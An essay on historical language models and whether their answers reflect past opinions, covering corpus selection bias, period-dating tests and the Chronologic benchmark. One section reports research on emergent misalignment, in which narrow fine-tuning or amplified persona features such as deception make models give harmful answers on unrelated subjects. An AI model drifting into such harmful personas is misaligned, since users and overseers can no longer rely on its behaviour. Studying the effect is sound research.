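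Whether a model gives way to an objection probably depends on the kinds of dialogue it learned from. TypewriterLM's tuning set includes catechisms, in which one side supplies all the answers, and parliamentary debates, in which speakers seldom give way. A chat version trained mostly on catechisms might keep instructing the user however good the objection was, and the user could mistake this habit of the genre for firm conviction.

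Testing how firmly a historical model holds a view would not be difficult. A researcher could ask the model for a verdict on votes for women, add a page of John Stuart Mill on the subject, ask again, and count how often the verdict changed over repeated runs. A second group of runs would use a page of Mill on an unrelated subject, to show how much of the change came from adding any text at all. No one seems to have published such a test of a historical model.

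### Old bird names and a modern model

Further training does alter the weights, and it can change a model's behavior on subjects the training didn't cover. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a modern model to give outdated names for bird species. According to the abstract in Bruce Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), the model then behaved "as if it's the 19th century in contexts unrelated to birds". For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A reader's comment on the same page identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

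The examples contained nothing about telegraphs. The commenter's explanation seems right. GPT-4.1's pretraining text includes many nineteenth-century writers, who used the old bird names and were old-fashioned about everything else too. It probably includes nobody who writes like a Victorian about birds and like a modern person about everything else. Fine-tuning could fit the examples by building a special rule for birds or by making nineteenth-century writing more probable in general. The general change is simpler because the model already learned to produce such writing in pretraining.

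In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked at how common such effects are. They built an automatic search for small fine-tuning sets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. One of their eight target behaviours was answering as if from the nineteenth century. They ran the search on one small model, then fine-tuned five others on every set they found. Of the sets that produced the nineteenth-century effect in the first model, 85% also produced it in all five others, compared with 72% across all eight behaviours.

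"Produced" here means only that the behaviour became more frequent after fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues describe the effects as often modest, and those of some sets did not recur when the researchers trained the model again. They note that Betley and colleagues found the same instability. So it is easy to push a model towards another century, but hard to predict how far it will shift on a given attempt.

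The explanation from nineteenth-century writers fits a broader account of language models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises this account as saying that models learn to simulate many different characters in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them. Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that such fine-tuning strengthens internal features that the models had acquired in pretraining, such as those linked to sarcasm or deception. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening features brought badly behaved models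 almost back to normal.

Old-fashioned opinions plausibly work the same way, but this is untested. If so, a small amount of fine-tuning changes which of the many kinds of writer in the training text a model's output resembles, rather than giving the model new values. The pretraining text would then set the range of opinions the model can readily express, and the last stage of training would strongly influence which of them becomes the default.

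The bird names provide limited evidence. The example in the abstract concerns technology, and a model that treats the telegraph as new may not defend the subjection of women, although it would be odd if its moral answers stayed entirely modern. The model also kept its modern pretraining, so the shift is probably incomplete, as it was in the fine-tuned prose that Underwood and colleagues tested.

The result suggests a source of error in historical models that is unrelated to leakage. Talkie's first tuning examples came from reference books such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, published in 1859. If a list of birds can shift a modern model by more than a century, several thousand polite answers about calling cards and condolence letters might shift talkie towards the opinions of etiquette writers, even on subjects their manuals never mention. This could happen even if every word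 of the tuning text were authentic, so a test for anachronisms would not detect it, but comparing the base and chat versions might.

The persona account also implies that it should be harder to move a historical model's views forward in time than to move a modern model's views back. A model with a 1913 cutoff has learned from the writing of suffragists and socialists, so a small tuning set could probably make it express their opinions more often. But its training text includes hardly any writing that takes it for granted that openly gay people can be teachers. A builder would presumably need many examples to make the model express that view reliably, because it hasn't already learned a kind of writer who holds it.

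The form of the training text also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents full of villains and domination did not reliably cause harmful behaviour, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers made from the same content did. This gives some support to the idea that a few misdated volumes in a corpus will change a model's expressed values less than a small set of example conversations written by a modern chatbot. The support is indirect because they studied harmful behaviour rather than period opinions, and fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

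### Settled adults and changing societies

Sociologists have found that adults change their minds less than one might think, so a default that only retraining can change may be less unlike a human being than it sounds. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two possible explanations for changes like this.

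One is that people keep updating their opinions. A person's answer $y$ in one interview is then the previous answer plus whatever has happened since:

$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}.$$

The other is that people have settled dispositions. Each person $i$ has a fixed tendency $U_i$, formed early in life, and the events of the day move the answer only for a while:

$$y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}.$$

Both equations allow answers to change between interviews. A changed answer should last if people update their views, but tend to go back if their views are settled.

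Kiley and Vaisey tested this on 183 questions and scales that the General Social Survey put to the same people three times between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were only temporary, either answer was equally likely to be the unusual one, so about half the group, or 129 people, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview. In fact, 147 did. The excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is the only sign of lasting change.

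This question was typical. There was no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 items, and no item showed it in more than about 5% of people. The main exceptions were the six questions about gay rights, which all showed some real updating. On a few subjects, such as whether most people can be trusted, adults under about 30 were still changing while older ones were not. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used a different statistical method and reported a stronger result. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of 536 comparisons and updating in 16%, with the rest unclear.

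Even if adults seldom change their opinions, a society can still change through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different opinions replace them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of the older half of adults support a ban on interracial marriage and 15% of the younger half do. Overall support is 42.5%. Thirty years later, the older half has died, support among the younger half is still 15%, and support among new adults is 3%. Overall support has fallen to 9% without anyone changing their mind.

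*The Effect of Age at Arrival* (2026) offers evidence that early years matter. It compares siblings who moved to the United Kingdom at different ages, and finds that those who spent more of their childhood there hold views on gender roles closer to those of people born in the country. Still, the evidence that adults' views are settled comes largely from interviews over about four years, which could miss slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six much longer surveys and argues that views are imprinted early but can still change after major life transitions. Vaisey and Kiley themselves warn that a settled opinion may change if circumstances change.

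The equation for settled dispositions describes a language model fairly well once its training is finished. The weights correspond to $U_i$, and the prompt and random sampling correspond to $v_{it}$. A leading question can change one answer, but it does not affect the next conversation. Change comes by replacement here too, when somebody trains a new model on later text.

The comparison between adults and language models fails in several ways. Adults' views have been observed to be settled, though a great public controversy can unsettle them, whereas a model's weights are fixed by design and no event in the world affects them. If someone resumes training, however, about 150 examples may shift the model's answers on every subject. Training on old names for birds, for example, may lead a model to treat the telegraph as a recent invention, which would be strange in an adult. The strongest influence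 on people also seems to come early, whereas the small sets of examples used at the end of a language model's training can have a disproportionate effect.

Someone who approves of working mothers in one interview will usually approve in the next, even if the country is divided on the subject. But a model trained on writing from both sides may approve in one answer and disapprove in the next, because its weights combine the views of thousands of authors. Asking it the same question 25 times is more like polling 25 writers than interviewing one writer 25 times.

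The training text differs from a living population, though, because it keeps the opinions of people who have died. When a builder moves a cutoff from 1913 to 1930, text written in 1820 remains in the corpus and counts as much per page as any other text. This is why the answers in the invented series of cutoffs fell by 30 points while the opinions of living writers fell by 50.

Training only on the last few decades before the cutoff would exclude most authors who had died by then, but even books published in a single year come from several generations. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (*Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, 2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. They found that 54.7% of the change over time is explained better by the author's year of birth than by the year of publication. Two novelists who published in 1913, one aged 70 and the other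 25, may have been shaped by quite different formative years. A narrower range of dates also leaves less training text, which is already scarce.

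## Whose past do the models speak for?

Both of those novelists were published, which most people of their time never were. A model trained on period text can represent how people of the period thought only if published writers thought like everyone else, or if researchers can correct for the difference. The Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD* describes historical models that could simulate the psychological responses of people in past societies, in effect creating populations of "virtual ancestors". Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that such uses rest on fragile assumptions, because literacy, genre and preservation have all shaped the archives the models learn from.

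### What drops out between a thought and a model

A thought from 1880 could reach a model only if the person who had it wrote it down, someone printed it, and a library kept a copy. Later, someone had to scan that copy and make the scan available, and software had to turn the image into text. Training then condensed the text into the model's weights.

Many people could not write. Around 1840, about a third of the men and half of the women who married in England and Wales signed the register with a mark instead of a name. Some of their words still reached print, for instance when a shorthand writer took down their evidence at the Old Bailey. But witnesses there answered questions about crimes such as theft, not about their views on marriage or empire. Those who did write produced very unequal amounts, so a corpus contains more text from prolific authors such as Anthony Trollope, who published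 47 novels.

Most writing was never printed. Anne Lister, a Yorkshire landowner who died in 1840, kept a diary of about five million words and used her own code for the parts about her love affairs with women. A relative published extracts from the uncoded parts in a Halifax newspaper about fifty years after her death. The first book to include the coded passages, edited by Helena Whitbread, came out in 1988. A model with a cutoff of 1930 could have learned about Lister's social and political life, but not what she wrote about same-sex relations, which is one of the twelve subjects on which Yakura and colleagues questioned talkie.

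Libraries were more likely to keep bound books than cheap printed sheets such as broadsides. The journalist Henry Mayhew estimated that broadsides about Frederick and Maria Manning, hanged for murder in 1849, sold two and a half million copies, but few buyers kept them. Even where a library has saved one, it adds only a few hundred words to a corpus, while a treatise on capital punishment that hardly anyone bought may add a hundred thousand. The treatise therefore has much more influence on a model's answer about the death penalty.

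Some surviving texts may also be unavailable to people building a corpus. The *Chicago Defender*, a black weekly newspaper, sold more than 100,000 copies an issue by 1920. Its main digital edition is in a commercial database that libraries pay for, so the builder of a free corpus can't simply download it. Handwritten sources are even harder to use because, as Polay and colleagues point out, most of the ones archives have digitised still haven't been transcribed.

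Transcription errors can also keep printed books out of a corpus. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko tested transcription software on 1,030 pages of eighteenth-century Russian books. Traditional OCR got between 21.55% and 45.96% of the characters wrong. If the errors were random, a five-letter word would be transcribed correctly between 5% and 30% of the time. Models that combine image recognition with language cut the error rate to 3.36%, but they also introduced systematic temporal biases. Anyone who builds a corpus with traditional OCR and discards bad transcriptions will lose most books like these, whatever opinions they contain.

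Small biases at each of these steps can add up to a large one. Suppose a share $p$ of the population holds some view, and at step $i$ the writing of people who hold it is $k_i$ times as likely to get through as the writing of people who don't. Then

$$\frac{p_{\text{corpus}}}{1-p_{\text{corpus}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times k_1k_2k_3k_4k_5.$$

If the population is evenly split and each of the five steps raises the odds of the view appearing by 30%, the odds become $1.3^5\approx 3.7$ to 1, and 79% of the corpus endorses the view. The steps could also cancel out. Nobody has estimated these factors for any of the moral questions put to talkie, so its answers can't be converted into an estimate of public opinion.

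Training, the last step, merges all the text that got through into a single set of weights, without a record of who wrote what. Benjamin Breen, the historian who writes Res Obscura, asked 70 instances of talkie for their profession, age and place of residence. The people described in the answers were overwhelmingly male, many lived in London, and their occupations included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (a typesetter). As Breen says, they look a lot like the people who wrote and made books. Asking for a profession probably exaggerates the imbalance between men and women, though, because a woman of the period was less likely to describe herself by one, even if she published novels.

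### One library and the worldview of 1913

Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from one source, Harvard Library's collections. Luo and colleagues used about 1,350 tokens from Harvard for every token from the Old Bailey trials, and the five American pamphlets they included are together about as long as a short novel.

If the model reproduces the frequencies in its text, the sources from outside Harvard can shift the share of answers that support a view by at most 2.3 percentage points, and only if every one of them disagrees with every Harvard book. An answer about strikes, for example, will therefore be based almost entirely on what one American university acquired. A university library buys for teaching and research and accepts gifts from people who own books, so it is more likely to have an economist's treatise on wages than a strikers' handbill.

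Whether the text was available also depended partly on decisions that technology companies made a century after the model's cutoff. According to the acknowledgements in *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), the Google Books team helped retrieve the volumes and made their release possible, and Microsoft and OpenAI supported the work with unrestricted gifts.

The books still don't all agree with each other. Harvard's collection includes many books by suffragists, abolitionists and socialists. A collection of this size must also overlap heavily with those of other research libraries, so a model trained on a different library's books might have given nearly the same answers.

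A small experiment could test whether the choice of library matters. The corpus includes 915 million tokens from books that the British Library scanned. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with about 46 million weights, roughly the size of the smallest Polish model. A researcher could train one model of that size on the British Library's books and another on an equally large sample of Harvard's, matched by decade, then compare the probabilities they assign to different endings of the same moral statements. Different results would mean that the choice of library matters, while similar results would be reassuring about that choice but not about print in general, since the two institutions collected for similar readers.

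### A corpus that ends in 1930 has no single present

Breen tested talkie before its release and is enthusiastic about the project, but he writes in Res Obscura that the model is not reliably grounded in 1930. When he asked 100 instances what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. Talkie might name Herbert Hoover as the current president, which would be right for 1930. In another answer it gave James Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his incoming successor, which fits only the winter of 1860–61.

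This happens because "now" in each training document means the year in which its author was writing. The corpus ends in 1930, but relatively little of it was written that year. People alive in 1930 had read old books too, but they knew which ones were old, and they gave more weight to the morning's newspaper than to a sermon from the 1850s. The mixture of dates discussed above therefore affects the balance of opinions and also leaves the model with no fixed standard for which opinions are current.

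The figure of 1860 is not a reliable date for talkie's corpus, however. Breen suspects that post-training on Victorian etiquette manuals moved the chat version towards that period, and he thinks the base model covers the 1920s perfectly well. Asking both versions the same question about the year would help test this explanation.

The wording of a prompt also affects which period the output resembles. Breen found that a request for a poem with a capital D in "Discoveries" produced rhyming verse like Tennyson's, while a more modern request produced something closer to the 1920s. The same could happen with moral questions. A question worded like a sermon might get an answer typical of the 1850s, and one worded like a newspaper poll might get an answer typical of the 1920s. A researcher who tried only one wording would report the answer as the view of 1930.

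### The dispute over talkie's corpus

Polay and colleagues object that talkie's confident answers about the past reflect only "its narrowest slice". They argue that talkie's makers used the text that was easiest to get instead of assembling a representative corpus, and that white, male and elite writers probably dominate that text.

Chloë Farr, one of the three critics, had raised the problem in an hour-long conversation with Nick Levine and Alec Radford five months before the release. By her account, she asked what the corpus would include and exclude and how they would acknowledge the gaps, and they showed only vague interest because they considered these questions outside their present scope. The release post listed the corpus problems as limitations and future directions, and included thanks to her for helpful discussions.

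Talkie's makers could not have trained a large model on a representative corpus in 2026 because, by the critics' own account, the ephemeral and multilingual sources needed for anything like the full archive don't exist in machine-readable form. But the makers could have described what was missing, and this part of the criticism seems right. David Duvenaud said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that they chose the date partly because they wanted to make everything publicly available, yet they have not released the corpus. Outsiders therefore can't measure how narrow it is, and Polay and colleagues can only call it "likely" dominated by elites.

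The critics are less convincing when they link the bigotry in talkie's answers to its narrow sources. They say the belief that women are intellectually inferior was "held largely by the white elite", but they give no evidence that other people rejected it. In 1972, about two in five white Americans still supported a law against interracial marriage, far too many to be an elite. A corpus with more working-class authors might have contained just as much prejudice.

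A narrow corpus leaves out the other side of the argument. Talkie produced a statement that it would not let a black professor teach its child. The professor, his students and the readers of the *Chicago Defender* would have objected. If their writing is scarce in the corpus, talkie will seldom produce views like theirs, and a user may conclude that nobody at the time disagreed.

Historians can work around one-sided sources. Polay and colleagues mention research that uses colonial ledgers to map the lives of enslaved people. A historian can use a ledger entry about a sale as evidence that a particular woman was separated from her children, although the clerk only meant to record a price. A model trained on ledgers learns to write more ledger entries. It could be useful to that historian in other ways, but it has no built-in tendency to identify what the clerk left out.

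### "Aggregate witnesses" and other replies

In the documentation for Ranke-4B, Göttlich and colleagues in the Zurich group concede much of this, warning that their models are not perfect mirrors of public opinion because published text "skews educated and toward dominant viewpoints". A description of the project says the models can act as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their era. Supporters could reasonably use that phrase to answer the critics, arguing that if the models represent only what people published, the absence of people who published nothing is a known limit rather than a mistake.

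Calling these models witnesses is still generous. A court can ask a witness where she was standing and how she knows what she reports, but a user can't reliably learn from Talkie or Ranke-4B which books an answer came from. Either model's answers may also combine opinions that no single author ever held.

The group also describes the models sometimes as a record of texts and sometimes as a guide to people. In their account of the Zurich workshop, Göttlich and colleagues hope that the models will let researchers explore how people in the past might have reasoned. In the same account, a participant named Ahmad warns that the models condense archives shaped by unequal survival, digitisation and language. For example, an English-language model asked about British rule in India will draw on writing by administrators, missionaries and Indians who published in English, but on very little written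 in Bengali or Tamil.

Yakura and colleagues more modestly call a historical model a "generative extension of what was written and preserved", rather than a representation of what people in 1930 believed. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, its size and cutoff, what the model is and is not meant to represent, and how the model compares with outside evidence from the period. This standard is sensible, although they use the phrase "interacting with historical minds" in their abstract.

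Their experiment also shows how easily readers forget the distinction between a model of old print and the people of the time. After a session with talkie, participants lowered their ratings of how much people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty. Levine and colleagues encourage this confusion when they introduce talkie by asking readers whether they have ever daydreamed about talking to someone from the past.

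Programmers on Hacker News argued about whether such a model has any value as evidence. One called its opinions an average of "a subset of a subset of humanity". Another defended it as an "interactive compression" of views not yet coloured by later events. A third asked what makes the compression valid, and said he would prefer a systematic presentation of the underlying data.

The third commenter has a good point. Searching books from 1900 can show how often they condemned divorce, with page references. A model is most useful for questions that nobody wrote about explicitly, which a search can't answer. "Extension" is the right word for what the model adds in those cases. That part needs testing, but there is no period text to check it against.

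### Claims that survive

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* proposes a "validity ladder" of textual, discursive and population-level claims. On the death penalty, for example, a textual claim would be that sentences in the corpus about hanging murderers usually go on to defend the practice. A discursive claim would be that published defenders relied more on what murderers deserve than on deterrence. A population-level claim would be that most people in 1930 supported hanging.

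Claims about text hold up best because researchers can check them. Underwood and colleagues score models against authentic passages from the period. No model they tested is fully persuasive yet, but they can measure how far each one falls short. Yakura and colleagues suggest a similar check for a single author, in which researchers continue a model's training on the author's writings up to some date, then compare its output with what the author wrote later.

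Some discursive claims are also defensible, particularly claims that an argument existed. If talkie produces an unfamiliar argument for spanking children and a historian then finds it in three sermons, the sermons are the evidence, and talkie's output only prompted the search. Claims that an argument did not exist are much weaker, since it may have circulated in speech, letters or unscanned newspapers. Claims about how common an argument was in print fall in between, because they depend on the corpus being a fair sample of print, which is uncertain for a collection from one library.

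The models can't support claims about a whole population without other evidence. Even a trend across models with different cutoffs would not be enough. If the selection factors in the equation above stayed the same between two dates, they would cancel out, and the change in the odds of a view in the corpus would match the change among the public. But these factors changed as literacy spread. By 1900, only about 3% of brides and grooms in England and Wales signed the marriage register with a mark instead of their name, compared with a third to a half sixty years earlier. A shift in printed opinion over those decades could therefore come from people changing their minds or from different people getting into print.

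Knowing the direction of the bias can still help. Suppose other records show that people who published were more likely than their neighbours to favour easier divorce. If nine-tenths of a representative sample of their writing opposed it, most of their neighbours probably opposed it too. This reasoning requires outside evidence about who published, and a check that the model's answers reflect how often each view appears in its training text.

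The problem is smaller when researchers want to study the people who wrote the text. Many historical questions concern judges, economists or members of Parliament, whose published words were part of how they governed. A model trained on parliamentary debates would still miss what members said in private, but researchers would not need it to represent millions of people who never spoke there.

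## Do they represent the past better than modern models asked to imitate it?

A historian who wants to know how members of Parliament talked about India in 1850 could ask a present-day commercial model to answer as a member from that year, instead of using a historical model. The commercial model is far more capable than talkie, and its training text probably included many of the same debates. The best commercial models now also write more convincing period passages than talkie does. But talkie gives a higher probability to what people of the period actually wrote than the modern models tested so far do, and that matters more for studying values.

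### Early tests of prompting and fine-tuning

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues trained a small model to guess when a passage was published, then used it to date language models' continuations of passages from books published in 1905–1914. GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century prose, even though the prompt gave the year of each book. The researchers compared the guessed dates for continuations and authentic passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one period example in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914 scored 0.006, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages scored 0.002.

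By that test, fine-tuning worked as well as training from scratch. But a program that only estimates dates probably relies on coarse clues, so the researchers also asked people. They chose 250 passages on subjects that look different a century later, such as Alsace (then part of Germany) and sunrise on the moon, which a writer in 1913 imagined as full of colour.

Three experts first judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. They found this hard, partly because they had to make judgments about values, such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" A new group of experts then saw four unlabelled answers to each question and picked the one they thought was authentic.

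| Source of the answer | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic prose, 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 6 | 4% |

If readers had been unable to tell the fine-tuned model's prose from authentic period prose, they would have chosen each about equally often. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period text. But they left GPT-1914 out of the human tests, so they did not show that people find a historical model more convincing than a fine-tuned one.

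Expert readers are also an unreliable standard. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) gave two English scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten by TimeCapsuleLLM. The scholars mistook genuine passages for machine text 45% of the time. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought the phrase "brick-and-mortar" came from the age of Amazon. He accepted a generated passage about a country parish as "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian". Two readers are too few for reliable percentages, but their mistakes are a good reason to have readers compare passages side by side instead of judging them one at a time.

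### How far a prompt can impose a false cutoff

A model can get the style right and still use later knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested this by telling modern models their knowledge ended on a given date. Some questions asked for a fact, such as who was president at the time. Others asked for the meaning of a word, such as "TikTok" in 2010, when it still meant the sound of a clock. A third kind, counterfactual questions, depended on later events without mentioning them. For example, a model told its knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them.

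Across three models, the instruction worked for about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the word meanings and 19.2% of the counterfactual questions. The test for word meanings was lenient, because a definition counted as a success even if it only moved closer to the older sense.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 17% for GPT-4o. But asking a model without this training to reason can make it do worse. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* found that adding "Let's think step by step" cut GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. Asking GPT-4o to first restate its cutoff date and recall relevant facts from before then raised its success rate to 66.4%.

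These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. The same basic instruction changed GPT-4o's answer on 14% of the counterfactual questions in the first study and 57% in the second. The second study kept only questions that every model could answer correctly without a cutoff. Neither paper tested moral questions, but moral questions probably resemble the counterfactual ones, since they seldom mention the later events that changed people's opinions.

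### What Chronologic asks

In September 2026, a larger team led by Ted Underwood published Chronologic, the most thorough test so far of how well models represent the past. The team wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, newspapers, textbooks, trial records and novels. They selected books at random from Institutional Books and dropped famous authors. Then they added texts from less represented perspectives, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo.

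Using obscure books makes it less likely that a commercial model has memorised the answers. As a check, four modern models were each asked to fill in 60 unguessable names from the books, and all 240 attempts failed.

| Question type | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 359 | Supply a missing phrase, sentence or opening sentence |
| Constrained generation | 158 | Write a short passage that fits a subject and setting |
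| Character modelling | 115 | Write a line of dialogue for a character in a novel |
| Knowledge | 94 | Give a fact or definition as the period understood it |
| Inference | 78 | Draw a conclusion, often from a textbook problem |
| Abstention | 62 | Recognise that nobody could have known the answer yet |

Every question comes with a description of its setting. For factual questions, this may be just "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". When the answer depends on the writer's point of view, the description also gives the kind of book and the author's background.

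One question is about how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. Macaulay was the British official whose 1835 memorandum argued for teaching Indians in English. The question is framed around a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, and the authentic answer credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay wrote. One of the wrong options comes from an 1882 report by a colonial government commission, which wrote that Macaulay's advocacy "turned the scale".

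The commission's answer is genuine Victorian prose and would be a good one if the setting were a colonial office in 1882. To get this question right, a model therefore has to match a nationalist's view of who deserved the credit as well as sound old. This makes it one of the questions in Chronologic most relevant to values.

Underwood and colleagues tested whether the descriptions of the setting matter by shuffling them, so that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, got questions with the wrong descriptions. Its score on the two writing tasks, constrained generation and character modelling, fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

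### Scoring by probability

Chronologic has two scoring methods. The first needs access to the model's probabilities but doesn't require the model to write anything. The researchers give the model the setting and the question, then average the log-probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer, much as in the surprisingness tests. They count a success if an authentic answer scores higher than all of the question's three to seven wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of successes.

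| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie, chat | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion weights | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Talkie's base model scores highest in every column, well ahead of its modern twin, which differs mainly in its training text. Talkie's 24.9% for generation is still poor, because guessing would succeed between 13% and 25% of the time with one authentic answer among four to eight options.

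Much of the lead on cloze questions seems to come from wording. Modern models can do worse than guessing on these questions because the answers are long enough for style to determine which is most probable, and present-day models wrote many of the wrong options. The results of fine-tuning Qwen support this explanation. Further training on just 119 old books, about 15 million tokens, raised its cloze score from 8.6% to 36.2%, almost level with talkie's. The training did not improve its score for knowledge and inference, and its generation score stayed well below talkie's.

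A simpler measure of probability can even favour a modern model. Grigorian and Yaghoobian measured perplexity on Victorian prose that was not in TimeCapsuleLLM's training data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. TimeCapsuleLLM scored 37.59, and Mistral-7B, a larger modern model, scored 16.50. The two models split text into tokens differently, but correcting for this would raise Mistral's score only to about 22.

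The two results are compatible because a large modern model can predict Victorian prose well and still assign a higher probability to a modern answer than to a Victorian one. Chronologic compares competing answers, so its result is closer to what a historian wants to know.

### Scoring what the models write

Most commercial models don't provide usable probabilities, so the second method has the tested model write an answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares that answer with an authentic one without being told which is which. The tested model passes if Claude rates its answer at least as good.

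The other 346 questions, which include all the writing tasks, get partial credit. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the new answer in pairs with the authentic and wrong ones, guided by a list of reasons for rejecting answers to that question. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, then gives each answer a strength $\theta$ so that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\theta_b)}}.$$

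The new answer's score depends on how far its strength is from the average strength of the authentic answers. Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that an average authentic answer gets 90 out of 100.

For example, one question was how an American army engineer in 1861 would have compared large smooth-bore guns with the new rifled ones. The two authentic answers had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, which gave it a score of about 16. It wrote that both kinds would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". This phrase probably lowered the score, because it suggests the writer knows which gun will win.

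A separate program estimates the date of each answer. "Date fidelity" is 100 when the program dates a model's answers as accurately as it dates authentic passages from the same years. The last column of the table gives the average error, where a positive number means the answers sound too modern.

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
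| talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 30.2 |
| talkie, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion weights | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 |

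GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra perform far better than talkie on every task, and both match the style of a given decade more closely, even though talkie was trained almost entirely on period text.

Talkie struggles partly because of its size and partly because it follows instructions badly. Its base model scores 39.5% on the cloze questions when scored by probability, but only 1.5% when it has to write the missing words itself. Among less capable models, talkie does rather well at the writing tasks, where its chat version beats GPT-4o and a Qwen model more than five times its size. The published results don't include a free-writing score for talkie's modern twin, which would have shown how much of this success comes from the old training text.

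Talkie's deficit on the writing tasks is also smaller than it looks. Six human readers compared 90 pairs of answers. Underwood and colleagues estimate from these choices that each 10-point difference between two models' scores adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. GPT-5.6 leads talkie by 38.8 points, so a reader would choose GPT-5.6's answer about 69% of the time.

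Using Claude as a judge raises two concerns. Claude may give higher ratings to answers like its own, and Underwood and colleagues say they would need a different judge to score Anthropic's models. It may also make the same mistakes about the past as other modern models. The human comparisons offer some reassurance, because readers agreed with the automated ranking about as often (68.9%) as they agreed with each other (66.7%). There is no sign that the choice of judge put talkie at a disadvantage. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers during post-training, so talkie's chat version had already been trained to write answers that a Claude model rates highly.

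### Why probabilities matter more for values

A high score for free writing shows that a model can produce at least one fitting answer, but not how often the period gave that answer. Suppose 60% of the articles on vivisection in British magazines of 1880 defended it and 40% attacked it. A model that wrote a flawless defence every time could get full marks, but a researcher who sampled it a hundred times would conclude that nobody in 1880 objected.

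Probabilities can show the balance between such views. Underwood and colleagues suggest measuring the probability a model assigns to each piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book as the stated date, country or type of book changes. This could show, for instance, that novels already presented some behaviour as normal while conduct books still condemned it. The researchers add that no model they tested is good enough yet for this experiment.

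Style also affects these probabilities, so the most useful comparison is between two statements that differ only in judgement. Some of Chronologic's wrong options come close because they are authentic answers with the meaning reversed. In the probability test on the harder questions, these reversed answers scored higher than the authentic ones only 17% of the time, compared with 55% for wrong answers written by language models. The published rate isn't broken down by model. If talkie scored reversed answers below authentic ones more often than its twin did, that would be better evidence that it represents old opinions as well as old prose style.

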